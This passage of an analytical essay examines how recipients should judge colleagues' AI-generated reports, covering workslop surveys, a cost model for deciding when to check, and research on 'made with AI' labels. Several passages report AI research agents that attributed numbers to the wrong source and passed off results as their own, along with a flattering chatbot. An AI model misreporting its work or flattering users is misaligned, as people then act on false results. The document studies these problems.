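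The participants' reaction to the adviser was partly reasonable. An adviser who misses a rule once may miss another, and next time there may be no assistant to catch it. But the reaction creates a problem for senders who use AI to check their own work. Suppose the sender of the market report tells the recipient that an AI check found two wrong figures and that they corrected both. The recipient now has a better report but, if they behave like Kim's participants, trusts the sender less. A colleague who made the same two errors without checking for them would keep the recipient's trust until someone else found the errors.

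## When should a recipient check AI-generated work before relying on it?

A report whose sender admits to correcting two errors is safer to use than one that nobody checked, whatever the recipient thinks of the sender. To decide whether to check a report, the recipient has to estimate how likely it is to contain a serious error, how much harm that error would do and how long it would take to find. Researchers have only rough figures for how often AI-generated work is flawed, and most come from asking the people who receive it.

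### What recipients say they receive

The best-known figures come from an online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers, conducted in August and September 2025 by BetterUp, which sells leadership coaching, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab. Fortune (2025) reports that 40% had encountered workslop in the past month. According to BetterUp, people spent an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes on each instance, about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work themselves. eWeek's *AI Tools Flood Workplaces With 'Workslop'* gives the average as 1 hour and 56 minutes.

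BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 a month per employee, and over $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. These figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 41% of employees who receive workslop (10,000 × 0.41 × $186 × 12 ≈ $9.2 million). The total also seems to count all of the recipients' time as lost, although by BetterUp's own figures most of it replaced time the sender would otherwise have spent. The company's net loss on each instance would be the extra 20 minutes plus the time the sender spent using the AI.

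*Workslop*, a later paper by Liebscher, Lee and colleagues (2026), reports a representative survey of 962 US desk workers. Choudhuri and colleagues cite its figures of 38% and 3.4 hours a month. The six researchers behind *Workslop* also wrote up the 2025 survey, so the similar results are not independent confirmation.

More people admitted to sending workslop than said they had received it. In the later survey, 52.7% said they had sent it. Sending it was more common among people who trusted AI highly and those whose employers encouraged them to use it. *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) reports that in the 2025 survey, one person in ten said at least half of the AI-generated work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality.

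The survey questions about sending and receiving workslop differed, so the gap between the answers may mean little. It could also exist because workslop looks finished, and some recipients act on it without noticing anything wrong. The surveys would then count recipients who spent two hours repairing a report but miss those who never realized it needed repair, and the missed cases matter most to someone deciding whether to check.

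In a survey at the software company JetBrains, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026, *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*) found that 55% of the 299 respondents had handled colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated, and spent an average of 1.6 hours a week on it. Over a month, that is about twice the figure from the US survey, but the JetBrains figure covers all suspected AI-generated material, including material that was perfectly good. Team leads were more likely than others to have handled such material (73% against 50%), perhaps because they receive more documents.

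All of these figures depend on what people remembered and suspected. To report workslop, people had to decide whether AI had produced a document, whether it was bad and how long they had spent on it. Even the expert readers in the study by Akpinar and colleagues couldn't reliably tell AI-written abstracts from human ones, so some of what people call workslop may be a colleague's own poor writing. The figures also don't show how much of the lost time is due to AI, because there is no matching estimate for poor reports written by hand.

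BetterUp also benefits if managers believe that the problem is large and that better leadership can solve it. Its infographic about the survey ends with an advertisement for a platform that, the company says, turns investments in AI into real performance gains. BetterUp's chief executive, Alexi Robichaux, wrote the follow-up article with Niederhoffer and Hancock, and it blames workslop on management. This interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, and Hancock is a Stanford professor.

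The headline figure of 40% is the share of workers who receive workslop, not the share of AI-generated documents that are bad. If everyone receives ten AI-generated documents a month and 5% of documents are bad, about 40% of people will receive at least one bad document, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.40. If everyone receives only two a month, about 23% would have to be bad to produce the same result. A recipient could easily misread the figure as meaning that 40% of AI-generated reports are worthless, which would be far too pessimistic in either case.

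### Real numbers in the wrong place

Researchers can measure errors more directly when they have the files behind a document. In a test called *Into the Unknown*, nine AI agents each tried to write a follow-up to each of 15 recent scientific papers, running their own experiments. An AI judge then checked all 135 follow-ups for integrity, for example by comparing the numbers in a paper with the recorded results, and only 21 passed.

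Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, checked whether the agents had invented their numbers by searching the agents' files for 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. Forty-five were settings, not results. Of the other 211, 158 came from the experiment the paper described, 47 came from elsewhere in the files, and 6 didn't appear at all. Easily traceable numbers were overrepresented in the sample. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that 81% of the unsupported numbers, those that didn't come from the described experiment, were real values from the wrong source.

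In one case, the agent reported a measure of variation as an average error. In another, it credited its new method with a score the baseline had achieved. A third number, presented as computing overhead, was the number of seconds a step had taken.

An AI model could make the same kind of mistake in the market report. It might take the market size from a real industry study but use the figure for the whole region instead of the country, or for the wrong year. A recipient who searches the study for the number will find it, and may conclude that the report is right. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried this kind of check by looking for each number anywhere in the agent's files, and it missed 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. To catch such an error, the recipient has to read enough of the source to see what the number measures.

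Checking with another AI model helps, but not enough to replace this reading. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence that the human checkers had seen. It recognised 95% of the supported numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones. The researchers' own program, which compared the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the files, accepted only 7 of the 53 but failed to confirm about half of the supported numbers. Many sound figures are hard to trace, so a recipient who can't trace a figure in the market report shouldn't conclude that it is false.

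The results show what kind of error to look for, but not how common errors are in office reports, because the agents were attempting open research problems and no human sender read their papers before the judge did. The integrity verdicts also depended on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI model judge 30 of the papers, it passed 12, while the first had passed 6.

### Distrust that is out of date

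The agents also differed widely, and newer models did better than older ones from the same company. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity test on 11 of its 15 papers, compared with 6 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 passed on 4, and its predecessor, Opus 5, on none. GPT-6 Astra judged these papers, including its own, but the second judge, Opus 5.5, also found OpenAI's agents the most reliable by a wide margin.

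A recipient who came to distrust AI drafts after a few bad ones last year may be judging a model the sender no longer uses. They may be even slower to notice the improvement than the participants in the experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, because recipients often don't know the sender has changed models.

Improvement can also be uneven within a single document. Opus 5.5 did almost as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on the judge's integrity criteria, but the researchers' program could confirm only 14% of its numbers, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers suspect that the judge mainly examined the headline numbers, which Opus 5.5 reported correctly, while many of its other numbers were no easier to trace than those of weaker models. They need more hand-checked examples to confirm this. If they are right, a correct headline number, such as the total market size, is weaker evidence than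 a recipient might think that the document's other numbers are reliable.

### Why polish is weaker evidence than it used to be

A recipient who can't check much might judge a report by its writing and organisation. This used to be a reasonable shortcut. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how an activity can reveal a person's quality even if it produces nothing useful, as long as it is easier for good candidates than for bad ones. For example, someone who understands a job can quickly write a specific, relevant application, while someone who doesn't would need much longer and may not bother.

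Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied how this kind of evidence changed when AI made writing easier. They used data from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their sample covered about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, which they split at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

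The researchers had an AI model score how closely each proposal fitted the job, using nine criteria such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal. They set a proposal's tailoring scores to zero if it was nearly a copy of another by the same worker. They estimated effort from the time between a worker's first click on the job and the application, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

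In that earlier period, a proposal one standard deviation above the average in tailoring improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to pay more for tailoring, because workers who put in more effort wrote more tailored proposals and were more likely to complete the job.

After ChatGPT's release, employers became much less willing to pay for tailoring, and a tailored proposal no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Among proposals that workers wrote with the website's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to take less time to write.

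These comparisons can't separate the loss of the signal from other changes after 2022, such as changes in the kinds of jobs employers posted. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the earlier market and simulated it without written proposals, so that employers could judge workers only by price and public record. Employers in the simulation hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The simulation assumes that proposals reveal nothing, so it shows the effect of losing the signal completely.

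A job application's main purpose is to show something about the writer. A report's is not, but recipients have also treated its polish as a sign that the sender spent time with the material. Suppose half of senders check their work, and that before AI, 80% of checked reports were polished but only 30% of unchecked ones were. A polished report then had a 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.30) chance of having been checked, or about 73%. If AI makes 95% of both kinds polished, the chance falls to 50%, the same as if the recipient hadn't looked at the report. Some of the workers surveyed by Choudhuri and colleagues complained that a fluent draft can hide the fact that nobody checked it.

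Even a well-known sender may not have checked AI-generated work. According to Lockey and Gillespie's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* (2025), Deloitte Australia apologised in October 2025 for a A$440,000 report to the federal government that contained several AI-generated errors.

Still, a colleague's record may be better evidence than a freelancer's. In Galdin and Silbert's model, what employers could see about workers, such as their reputation on the website, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Someone who has worked with the sender for years usually knows more than a star rating shows, including whether the sender tends to check things.

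### When an hour of checking is worth it

The recipient can weigh the effort of checking a report against the harm of acting on its errors. In the earlier example, one AI draft in five has a serious error and half of senders check their drafts. If a check instead catches and fixes 80% of the errors, the chance of a serious error is 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 when the sender checked the report and 0.20 when the sender didn't. A recipient who doesn't know whether the sender checked should use the average, 0.12.

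These inputs are assumptions. Software teams record enough about their work for researchers to study errors in AI-written code, but offices rarely keep such records for reports. The share of senders who check is also a guess. Two thirds of people in the survey of 47 countries had relied on AI output without evaluating it. But when SHRM, a US association for human resources professionals, surveyed 5,875 workers in March and April 2026, 65% reported moderate to significant effort in reviewing and editing AI output. The same person can check one document and skip the next, so neither figure shows what share of documents people check.

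Now suppose that acting on a serious error costs 10 hours of work to put right. The recipient can check the report in one hour, and this check also catches 80% of the errors that remain. If r is the chance of a serious error, relying on the report without checking costs an average of

10r hours

Checking first costs the hour, plus 10 hours whenever the check misses an error:

1 + 10 × 0.2 × r = 1 + 2r hours

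Checking is cheaper when 10r is greater than 1 + 2r, which means when r is above 0.125. More generally, a check is worth making when

r > (cost of the check) / (share of errors it catches × cost of an error)

| What the recipient knows | Chance of a serious error | Average cost of relying | Average cost of checking first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sender checked | 0.04 | 0.40 hours | 1.08 hours | Rely |
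| The sender didn't check | 0.20 | 2.00 hours | 1.40 hours | Check |
| Nothing about checking | 0.12 | 1.20 hours | 1.24 hours | Rely, narrowly |

A recipient who doesn't know which reports the senders checked should rely on all of them, and will lose an average of 1.2 hours per report. If they do know, they can rely on the checked reports and check the rest. The average loss is then half of 0.40 plus half of 1.40, or 0.9 hours. This saves 18 minutes per report, or 30 hours over 100 reports.

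By comparison, the recipient's general attitude to AI hardly matters in this example. Someone who trusts every AI draft spends 1.20 hours per report, and someone who distrusts and checks every draft spends 1.24. Both treat safe and risky reports alike.

Learning that AI drafted a report doesn't help the recipient choose which AI drafts to check, because AI drafted the reports with a 4% risk as well as those with a 20% risk. It could change the recipient's estimate for the whole group, for example if they had assumed that a person wrote the report and that people make fewer errors.

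The table is based on the optimistic assumption that the recipient's check catches 80% of the errors a careful sender missed. The sender and recipient may overlook the same errors, such as a market size that is real but for the wrong year. If so, checking a report the sender has already checked would be worth even less than the table shows.

#### When senders claim checks they didn't make

The time saved depends on senders telling the truth. Suppose half of those who didn't check say they did. Out of 100 reports, 75 come with a claim that they were checked, and 25 of those claims are false. The chance of a serious error in a report with such a claim is (50 × 0.04 + 25 × 0.20) / 75, or about 0.093. That is still below 0.125, so the recipient should rely on these reports and check the other 25. The average time per report is 0.75 × 0.93 + 0.25 × 1.40, or 1.05 hours. If everyone who didn't check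 says they did, every report comes with the same claim and the average goes back to 1.2 hours.

If f is the share of non-checkers who falsely claim to have checked, the recipient loses an average of 0.9 + 0.3f hours, so each false claim reduces the time saved. At these stakes, though, false claims never leave the recipient worse off than having no information, because without it the recipient would have relied on every report anyway.

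That changes when errors waste more time. Suppose that acting on an error wastes 20 hours. Checking is then worthwhile when the risk of an error is above 0.0625, and a recipient with no information should check everything, losing 1.48 hours on average. If senders said honestly whether they had checked, the average would fall to 1.3 hours. But if half of the senders who haven't checked claim that they have, and the recipient believes them, it rises to 1.85 hours. This is more than if nobody had said anything, because the recipient skips checks they would otherwise have made.

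If an error wastes 20 hours, a recipient who knows how common false claims are is better off ignoring statements that work was checked, and checking everything, once about one in six people who didn't check says they did. The statements could therefore be useless for more important work even in a fairly honest office.

Recipients may also go wrong by doubting honest senders. In the rely-or-verify game, only 24% of managers relied on an AI user's word about working time. If recipients are just as doubtful when senders say they have checked a report, they will recheck reports that don't need it, and the senders' checking will have saved them no work.

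#### Shorter checks and changing error rates

The recipient can also check only part of a report. Suppose that the market size is the figure most likely to lead to a bad decision, and that spending 15 minutes on it would catch 40% of the serious errors. For a report that the sender may or may not have checked, the check and the errors it misses would take 0.25 + 10 × 0.12 × 0.6 = 0.97 hours on average, which is nearly as good as knowing which senders checked. The 40% is invented, and a short check would catch much less if the errors were spread evenly through the report.

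The right amount of checking also changes as models improve. Suppose a recipient started checking every report when 40% of AI drafts had a serious error and half of senders checked their drafts. The average risk of an error reaching the recipient was 0.24, so checking every report made sense. If a better model lowers the share of flawed drafts to 10%, the average risk falls to 0.06. The recipient would then lose an average of 0.6 hours per report by relying on them all unchecked, compared with 1.12 hours by still checking every one.

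A recipient who records how often their checks find errors can notice when AI-generated reports become more reliable. For example, they may have once found an error in about one report in five, and now find one in about one in twenty. Someone who responded to the early errors by throwing away AI-generated reports unread has no such record, and so no reason to change their mind.

For the market report, 10 hours is much too low an estimate, since launching in the wrong country could waste months of work. If an error would waste 1,000 hours, a one-hour check is worthwhile whenever the risk of an error is above about 0.1%, so the recipient should check the report even if a careful sender has already done so. A statement of what the sender checked helps the recipient decide where to look. If the sender writes that they compared the competitors' prices with public price lists but took the market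 size straight from the AI, the recipient should spend the hour on the market size.

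## Does a label saying "made with AI" help recipients judge the work?

Recipients can learn something about how the sender made the work from a label saying "made with AI", but they still have to guess whether the work is any good. Many publishers and online platforms now ask for this label, which takes almost no effort to write, unlike a statement of what the sender checked.

The label is useful if it raises discernment. Suppose a recipient gets 100 reports a year, and AI drafted half of them. Serious errors affect 20% of the AI drafts and 10% of the others, so AI drafted 40 of the 85 sound reports and 10 of the 15 flawed ones. If a label makes the recipient accept AI drafts 20 percentage points less often, they reject eight more sound reports and two more flawed ones. Discernment changes by

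0.20 × (10/15 − 40/85) ≈ 0.04

The bracket is the share of flawed reports that carry the label minus the share of sound reports that carry it. The label therefore helps only to the extent that AI-drafted reports are worse than others. The gain is zero if the two are equally good or if AI drafted every report.

### Labels on true and false headlines

Altay and Gilardi (2024) gave the first clear result in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* by varying both who wrote a headline and whether it was true. In their first experiment, 1,976 people in the United States each saw 16 headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Half were true and half false, and ChatGPT had written half of each kind. Some participants saw all the AI headlines labeled as AI-generated. Others saw the label on only some of the AI headlines, or on headlines written by people.

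Participants who saw no labels rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones on a six-point scale. The AI label lowered accuracy ratings by 0.21 points, about equally for true and false headlines, so the gap between them stayed at about 1.3 points. Human-written headlines mislabeled as AI were rated 0.12 to 0.20 points less accurate, depending on the comparison. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions slightly more accurate than the originals.

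Other participants saw the word "false" on the false headlines. Those headlines lost 0.58 points and the true ones hardly changed, which puts discernment at about 1.9. That label worked because somebody had already checked the headlines. The person who receives the market report usually doesn't have the result of such a check.

The second experiment, with 3,003 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, tested why the AI label lowers belief. Some participants read a definition of "AI-generated" before they started. When the definition was that AI had only improved the style, or had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, the label had no statistically significant effect. When the definition was that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, ratings fell by about as much as with no definition. Altay and Gilardi conclude that readers assume full automation unless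 somebody tells them otherwise. If a sender used AI to tidy the sentences of the market report, labeling it "made with AI" may lead the recipient to think that AI also did the research.

The AI label's effect was small, at 2.7 percentage points against 9.3 for the "false" label. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also found a drop in perceived accuracy in a probability sample of UK adults, though with limited broader effects, so the drop probably isn't specific to paid online panels.

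Labels may also change how people read unlabelled content. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect, but studies with images have. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labelling AI images reduced belief in the false claims that the images illustrated. Participants also became more sceptical of true claims with a labelled image, and more receptive to false claims with a human-made one. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling on social media, lists further research with the same side effects. In an office where some senders label their AI drafts, recipients might similarly start to assume that somebody wrote and checked an unlabelled report by hand.

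### What happens when the label says more

A fuller label might help if readers assume the worst about a bare one. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, had people read short news articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. Each participant read four articles without a disclosure, then eight with one. Some saw a one-line disclosure, while others saw a paragraph listing what the AI had done, with a note that a person had reviewed the article and an address for reporting errors. Participants could spend a token to see an article's source, and after every four articles they said whether they would subscribe to the outlet.

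| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article, out of 15 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Articles whose source participants chose to see | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Willing to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Trust ratings hardly moved, and the drop for the detailed label was statistically significant only for lifestyle articles. Participants' choices changed more, and they looked up sources more often when they knew AI had been used. That is roughly what recipients ought to do with a report they can't vouch for. But the source lookup showed only the news organisation's name and a headline, and in interviews more participants said they looked up sources out of interest in the topic than because they doubted the article. Because the researchers planted no errors, we can't tell from the extra lookups whether anyone became better at spotting a bad article.

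The experiment was also small. The researchers recruited 40 people and excluded six who hadn't noticed or read a disclosure, although the instructions told them to. Recipients working to a deadline would presumably miss more disclosures. Everyone read the articles without disclosure first, so practice with the token system may explain some of the increase, and a few participants said they spent a token just to see what would happen.

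Two thirds of the participants preferred the detailed version, which lost the outlet the most subscriptions. That loss is hard to reconcile with Altay and Gilardi's result, because readers of the detailed version were told that a person had reviewed the article. This may be because a paragraph above every article keeps reminding readers of the AI, while people stop thinking about a definition they read at the start of a survey.

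Labels can also change what people think of an AI without changing how much it influences them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports this result from an experiment in which 2,610 people talked to the same flattering chatbot, some of them under a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong.

### Readers who welcomed the label

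Among specialists, disclosure had the opposite effect on trust. Akpinar and colleagues told about half of their 69 readers how each research abstract had been produced, and the rest had to guess. On a scale from −2 to 2, readers who were told gave AI-edited abstracts an average trust rating of 0.83, compared with 0.28 among those who guessed. The ratings were 0.78 and 0.38 for human-written abstracts, but nearly the same, 0.54 and 0.51, for abstracts written entirely by the model.

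Each reader then saw all three versions of an abstract and picked a favourite. Among readers who knew how each version was produced, 55% chose the AI-edited one, while those who had to guess showed no clear preference.

The written comments suggest why knowing helped. Readers who had to guess looked for signs of AI, and one took a human author's complicated phrasing as proof of it. Readers who already knew wrote more about missing figures and whether the abstract explained its results. If the same thing happened with the market report, a label would let the recipient focus more on the sales forecast. However, the researchers didn't compare accurate abstracts with inaccurate ones, so readers who preferred the edited versions may only have preferred smoother prose. The groups were also small, and all of the readers had used AI models.

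In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues had 261 people in Japan read texts such as apology letters, encyclopedia entries and policy reports, and rate the author. The researchers then told participants that AI had generated or edited some percentage of the text, from 0% to 100%, highlighted the sentences in question and asked them to rate the author again. GPT-4o had actually written all of the texts, and the researchers had picked the percentages and the sentences at random.

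The larger the share of the text that participants were told AI had written, the lower they rated the author's trustworthiness, competence, likability and goodwill. The percentages were assigned at random, so the drop did not reflect the quality of the text. Participants who knew more about AI were more lenient. Some participants raised their ratings when told that AI had written 0% of the text.

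Readers explained in writing why they changed their minds. Of the 103 comments that accused the author of too little effort, 77 came from people who had learned that AI produced at least half of the text. Of the 183 that called the AI a reasonable aid, 125 came from people who had learned that it produced less than half.

### Why the results differ

Nakano and colleagues found that trust fell most for letters to friends, where readers felt sincerity was lacking. One participant doubted an apology because AI had supposedly written a tenth of it. With encyclopedia entries, tutorials and reports, readers more often complained about the author's credibility and expertise. One wrote that "it's unclear whether the author has actually verified that information". The recipient of the market report would have good reason to wonder the same, and the label doesn't show whether the author checked.

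Results also depend on how much AI involvement the label states. Readers reacted mildly or not at all when they heard that AI had edited a text or drafted it from a person's sources. They reacted most strongly when they heard, or assumed, that AI had done everything. A label that says only "made with AI" covers both cases, so readers react the same way to careful and careless senders.

The effect of a label also depends on what readers already assumed. The specialists who had to guess thought 43 of the 98 abstracts were human work edited by AI, so learning that a model had edited an abstract was hardly a shock. Someone who had never thought of AI would have to revise their assumptions more. *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, by Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar, measured how often people consider that AI may have been used.

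### Why senders stay silent

Zhu and Molnar asked 647 people in the United States to imagine getting an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you note from a friend, an application for a nanny job, a cover letter, or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. The researchers told some participants that Alex had written the whole email, some that a chatbot had, and some that it could be either. They told the rest nothing about who wrote it, as is usual in real life. Everyone rated Alex on ten traits, such as trustworthiness, skill and diligence.

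On a standardised scale where 0 is the average, participants rated Alex 0.39 when they knew Alex was the author and −0.94 when they knew Alex had used a chatbot. Participants who were told nothing rated Alex 0.43, about the same as those who knew Alex was the author. Yet 46% of all participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message within the past two weeks.

Participants who knew that it could be either gave Alex 0.13. Zhu and Molnar treat this as an average of the two certain cases, weighted by how likely people think each one is:

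impression when unsure = p(human) × impression of an author + p(AI) × impression of an AI user

Solving for p(AI) gives about 19%. Under the same formula, disclosing AI use moves the rating from the uncertain level to the AI level, a drop of p(human) × (0.39 + 0.94). The drop would be the full 1.33 points for a reader who suspected nothing, but only half that for a reader who already saw a 50% chance that AI wrote the message. This may be part of the reason why disclosure did so little harm among machine-learning specialists, and it suggests that the penalty will shrink as people come to expect AI.

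*People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a second experiment with 654 people, run seven months later, gave the same result as the first, and that heavy users of AI were no more suspicious than others. Molnar told Dolan that people who write with AI risk little unless they admit it, and asked, "And why would they?"

The experiments covered imagined messages written wholly by AI, and participants judged the sender, not the quality of the message. Office workers may be warier, judging by how many people in the JetBrains survey suspected that colleagues had sent them AI-generated material. People do become suspicious when they have a reason to. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) found that 4.4% of 863 critical Amazon reviews of bestsellers accused the book of being AI-written. The share was 35% for books about generative AI and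 below 6% in every other category. Some reviewers had evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist, while others used "AI-generated" to mean shallow writing.

So a sender who says nothing about AI usually escapes the penalty that those who disclose it pay.

### How often people disclose, and why they don't

Researchers know most about disclosure in academic papers, which are public and often have to include a statement. Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026), in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, cite a review of more than 2,000 medical education articles, about 2.5% of which disclosed any AI use. In a survey of 816 researchers, 81% had used AI somewhere in their work. The figures come from different groups, but that can't explain such a wide gap. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, cite an estimate that journals in early 2025 had about 40 papers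 with statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

Computer scientists disclose AI use more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosure statements in 40% of papers accepted in 2025 by EMNLP, a language-processing conference, and in 64% of 2026 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They also surveyed 109 computer scientists, who thought disclosure mattered most when AI had helped design the research or had worked with little human supervision. Yet the statements mostly reported using AI to polish text and edit code. Respondents also expected authors to take responsibility for the AI-assisted work, but authors did not do so in 98% of the EMNLP statements and 77% of the ICLR statements.

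Ahmetoglu and colleagues sort the reasons for silence into three kinds:

- **Social.** People fear that others will think them less competent. Almog's remote workers acted on a similar fear.
- **Cognitive.** People forget what the AI did. In one experiment, participants who had written partly alone and partly with AI often couldn't say a week later which ideas had been their own.
- **Emotional.** Some people feel guilty about using AI for work that they think should take effort, and those who own up to it report shame or unease.

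Unclear rules add to the problem. Mohapatra and Pruthi found a policy at 35 of 65 conferences, but none of the major computing societies behind most of those policies specified what a statement should contain. Some people also see no need to disclose. About a third of the specialists in the study by Akpinar and colleagues disagreed that authors should always report AI use. Choudhuri and colleagues found that 5% of their respondents at Microsoft rejected special disclosure or thought the obligation was the reverse, including one who considered it irresponsible not to use AI.

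Some of these obstacles are easy to reduce. Ahmetoglu and colleagues built a form that asks authors where they used AI and writes the disclosure statement for them. The 31 academics who tried it produced longer, more complete statements than they had written unaided, and felt no less comfortable with them. A form can help senders remember where they used AI and save them effort, but it does little for someone who has decided that not disclosing is safer.

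### Voluntary or mandatory disclosure

The argument for leaving disclosure to the sender is that they know when it matters. They can mention that AI produced a sales forecast and leave out that it corrected the spelling. They also don't have to write a meaningless sentence to satisfy a rule.

Labels can mislead recipients about unlabelled work. Suppose AI drafted 80 of 100 reports, and a quarter of the senders who used it say so. The recipient then sees 20 labelled reports and 80 unlabelled ones, of which 60 are AI drafts. An unlabelled report has a 75% chance of being an AI draft, but recipients who think like Zhu and Molnar's participants will assume a colleague wrote it themselves. They will doubt the 20 labelled reports most, which is a mistake if senders who disclose AI use also tend to be careful.

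If everyone had to label AI use, a missing label would be informative, and honest senders would no longer stand out. Evidence from ICLR suggests that a strict enough rule changes what people write. In 2026, the conference required authors to disclose their use of AI models, and 64% of submissions included a statement. For 2027, it made a section on AI use mandatory. Leysen and colleagues read that section in 160 submissions and found no authors who reported using no AI. AI use probably grew in the meantime, but hardly by enough to explain the whole difference.

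But requiring disclosure doesn't ensure that people tell the whole truth. Some of the 160 statements were so vague that "assist with writing this paper" might have meant anything from correcting grammar to doing the research itself. Employers can't reliably detect AI text, so the people who follow the rule are those who would have been honest anyway. Making disclosure mandatory also didn't reduce the penalty for disclosing in Schilke and Reimann's experiments.

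For work between colleagues, there is a stronger case for a rule about what the statement must contain. In a survey by Choudhuri and colleagues, 12% of workers wanted coworkers to say both that they had used AI and how much it had contributed. One respondent asked senders to "be clear what & how much you validated". A rule that requires senders to say what they validated and how much is harder to satisfy with a stock phrase, and the answer helps the recipient decide whether to check the report.

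Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires AI companies to make clear to people that they are dealing with a chatbot and to put machine-readable marks on generated content. Organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI-written text on matters of public interest, must disclose that AI was used, although *More Human or More AI?* (2026) notes an exemption for content that a person has reviewed. The duty to disclose AI-written text covers only published text, so it doesn't apply to a market report that one colleague sends to another, though the file may contain the AI company's hidden mark.

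### When the recipient is an AI model

A busy recipient may ask an AI model whether the market report is any good, and the model will read the label too. Leysen and colleagues tested how AI reviewers respond to such statements by changing only the section on AI use in 150 of the ICLR submissions. One version said that the authors had used no AI, and others said that they had used it for polishing, for code or for help with the research. In another, AI had planned and run the experiments as an agent while the authors reviewed each step, and in the most extreme, AI had done everything. Six AI models from Anthropic, Google and a company called TypeSafe AI scored the papers from 0 to 10 in 23,652 reviews.

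Statements that AI had helped with polishing, code or research made no significant difference to any reviewer's ratings. When the paper said that AI had done all the work, every reviewer rated it lower, by 0.2 to 4.1 points. Three of the six reviewers marked papers down for the statement about an agent, by 0.1 to 0.5 points on average. These results resemble Altay and Gilardi's findings with human readers, who objected to full automation but not to AI help.

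Losing half a point can decide whether a paper gets in. The researchers simulated a conference in which a single AI reviewer accepts the top 27% of papers, then had one accepted paper at a time disclose that an agent had run its experiments. Reviewers are inconsistent, so some papers would have dropped out on a second reading anyway. With the three reviewers that penalised agents, the disclosure pushed out a further 8 to 18% of the accepted papers. A manager who reads only the top three of ten reports ranked by a model could miss a sound one in the same way.

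There is some basis for doubting fully automated research, since few papers in the *Into the Unknown* test passed its integrity check. But these reviewers could read the whole paper, and they lowered the rating without checking the code or the data. Leysen and colleagues argue that doubt should lead to closer scrutiny, and suggest that conferences collect the statements without showing them to AI reviewers.

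The study used one wording for each level of AI use, and the models ran with little reasoning, so a more thorough reviewer might react differently. The researchers state that Claude wrote the code and drafted the text while they reviewed every step, which is similar to the AI use that three of their reviewers penalised.

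## Do signals about evidence and checking work better than labels?

The recipient of the market report can't tell from a "made with AI" label whether anyone checked the market size against its source. The sender could instead attach something that helps the recipient judge whether the report is right, such as the sources for each figure or a note of what they checked. In experiments, readers who saw evidence for claims got much better at telling true ones from false ones. But in the two experiments with the largest effects, the researchers made sure the evidence display was never wrong.

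### What recipients ask for

Choudhuri and colleagues asked the workers they surveyed at Microsoft what they considered good and bad practice when a coworker uses AI on work that reaches them. About 990 people answered in their own words. The researchers sorted the answers into themes, which they call "AI work etiquette". These are some of the obligations people mentioned:

| What the sender should do | Share who mentioned it |
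|---|---|
| Read and verify the work before sending it | 63.6% |
| Understand it well enough to explain it and answer for it | 21.8% |
| Challenge the AI's answers instead of accepting them | 16.6% |
| Say that AI was involved, and how much | 11.9% |
| Say what they checked | 4.8% |

People weren't given a list to choose from, so the percentages count only those who thought to mention a point. Someone who expects senders to check everything may see no need for a note about it. But recipients can't see the checking that most of these people want, so they need some such note to know whether it happened.

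When people aren't told whether work was checked, they look for clues. In the survey, 149 respondents complained about work that showed no sign of human attention, and about half of them took typical AI phrasing or formatting as evidence that nobody had reviewed it. One said long dashes sometimes made them distrust the information. But dashes are weak evidence, since a sender may leave them in after checking every figure or quickly remove them without checking anything.

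Fourteen respondents also objected to notes that ask the recipient to verify the work. One wrote, "it's as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!" The complaint is about who does the checking, but an honest note of this kind still gives the recipient useful information. In the earlier example, where acting on an error wastes ten hours, a recipient who knows nothing about the sender's checks should rely on the report, while one who knows that nobody checked it should check it.

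Senders can paste the same label onto every document, whether or not they checked it, and the label doesn't identify which figures need attention. If recipients also think less of people who attach it, senders who skipped the check have a reason to leave it off. Seventeen respondents were willing to accept rough AI output if the sender described it as rough. One suggested a note describing the work as a prototype and listing what the sender will validate for the next version, which leaves the remaining checks with the sender.

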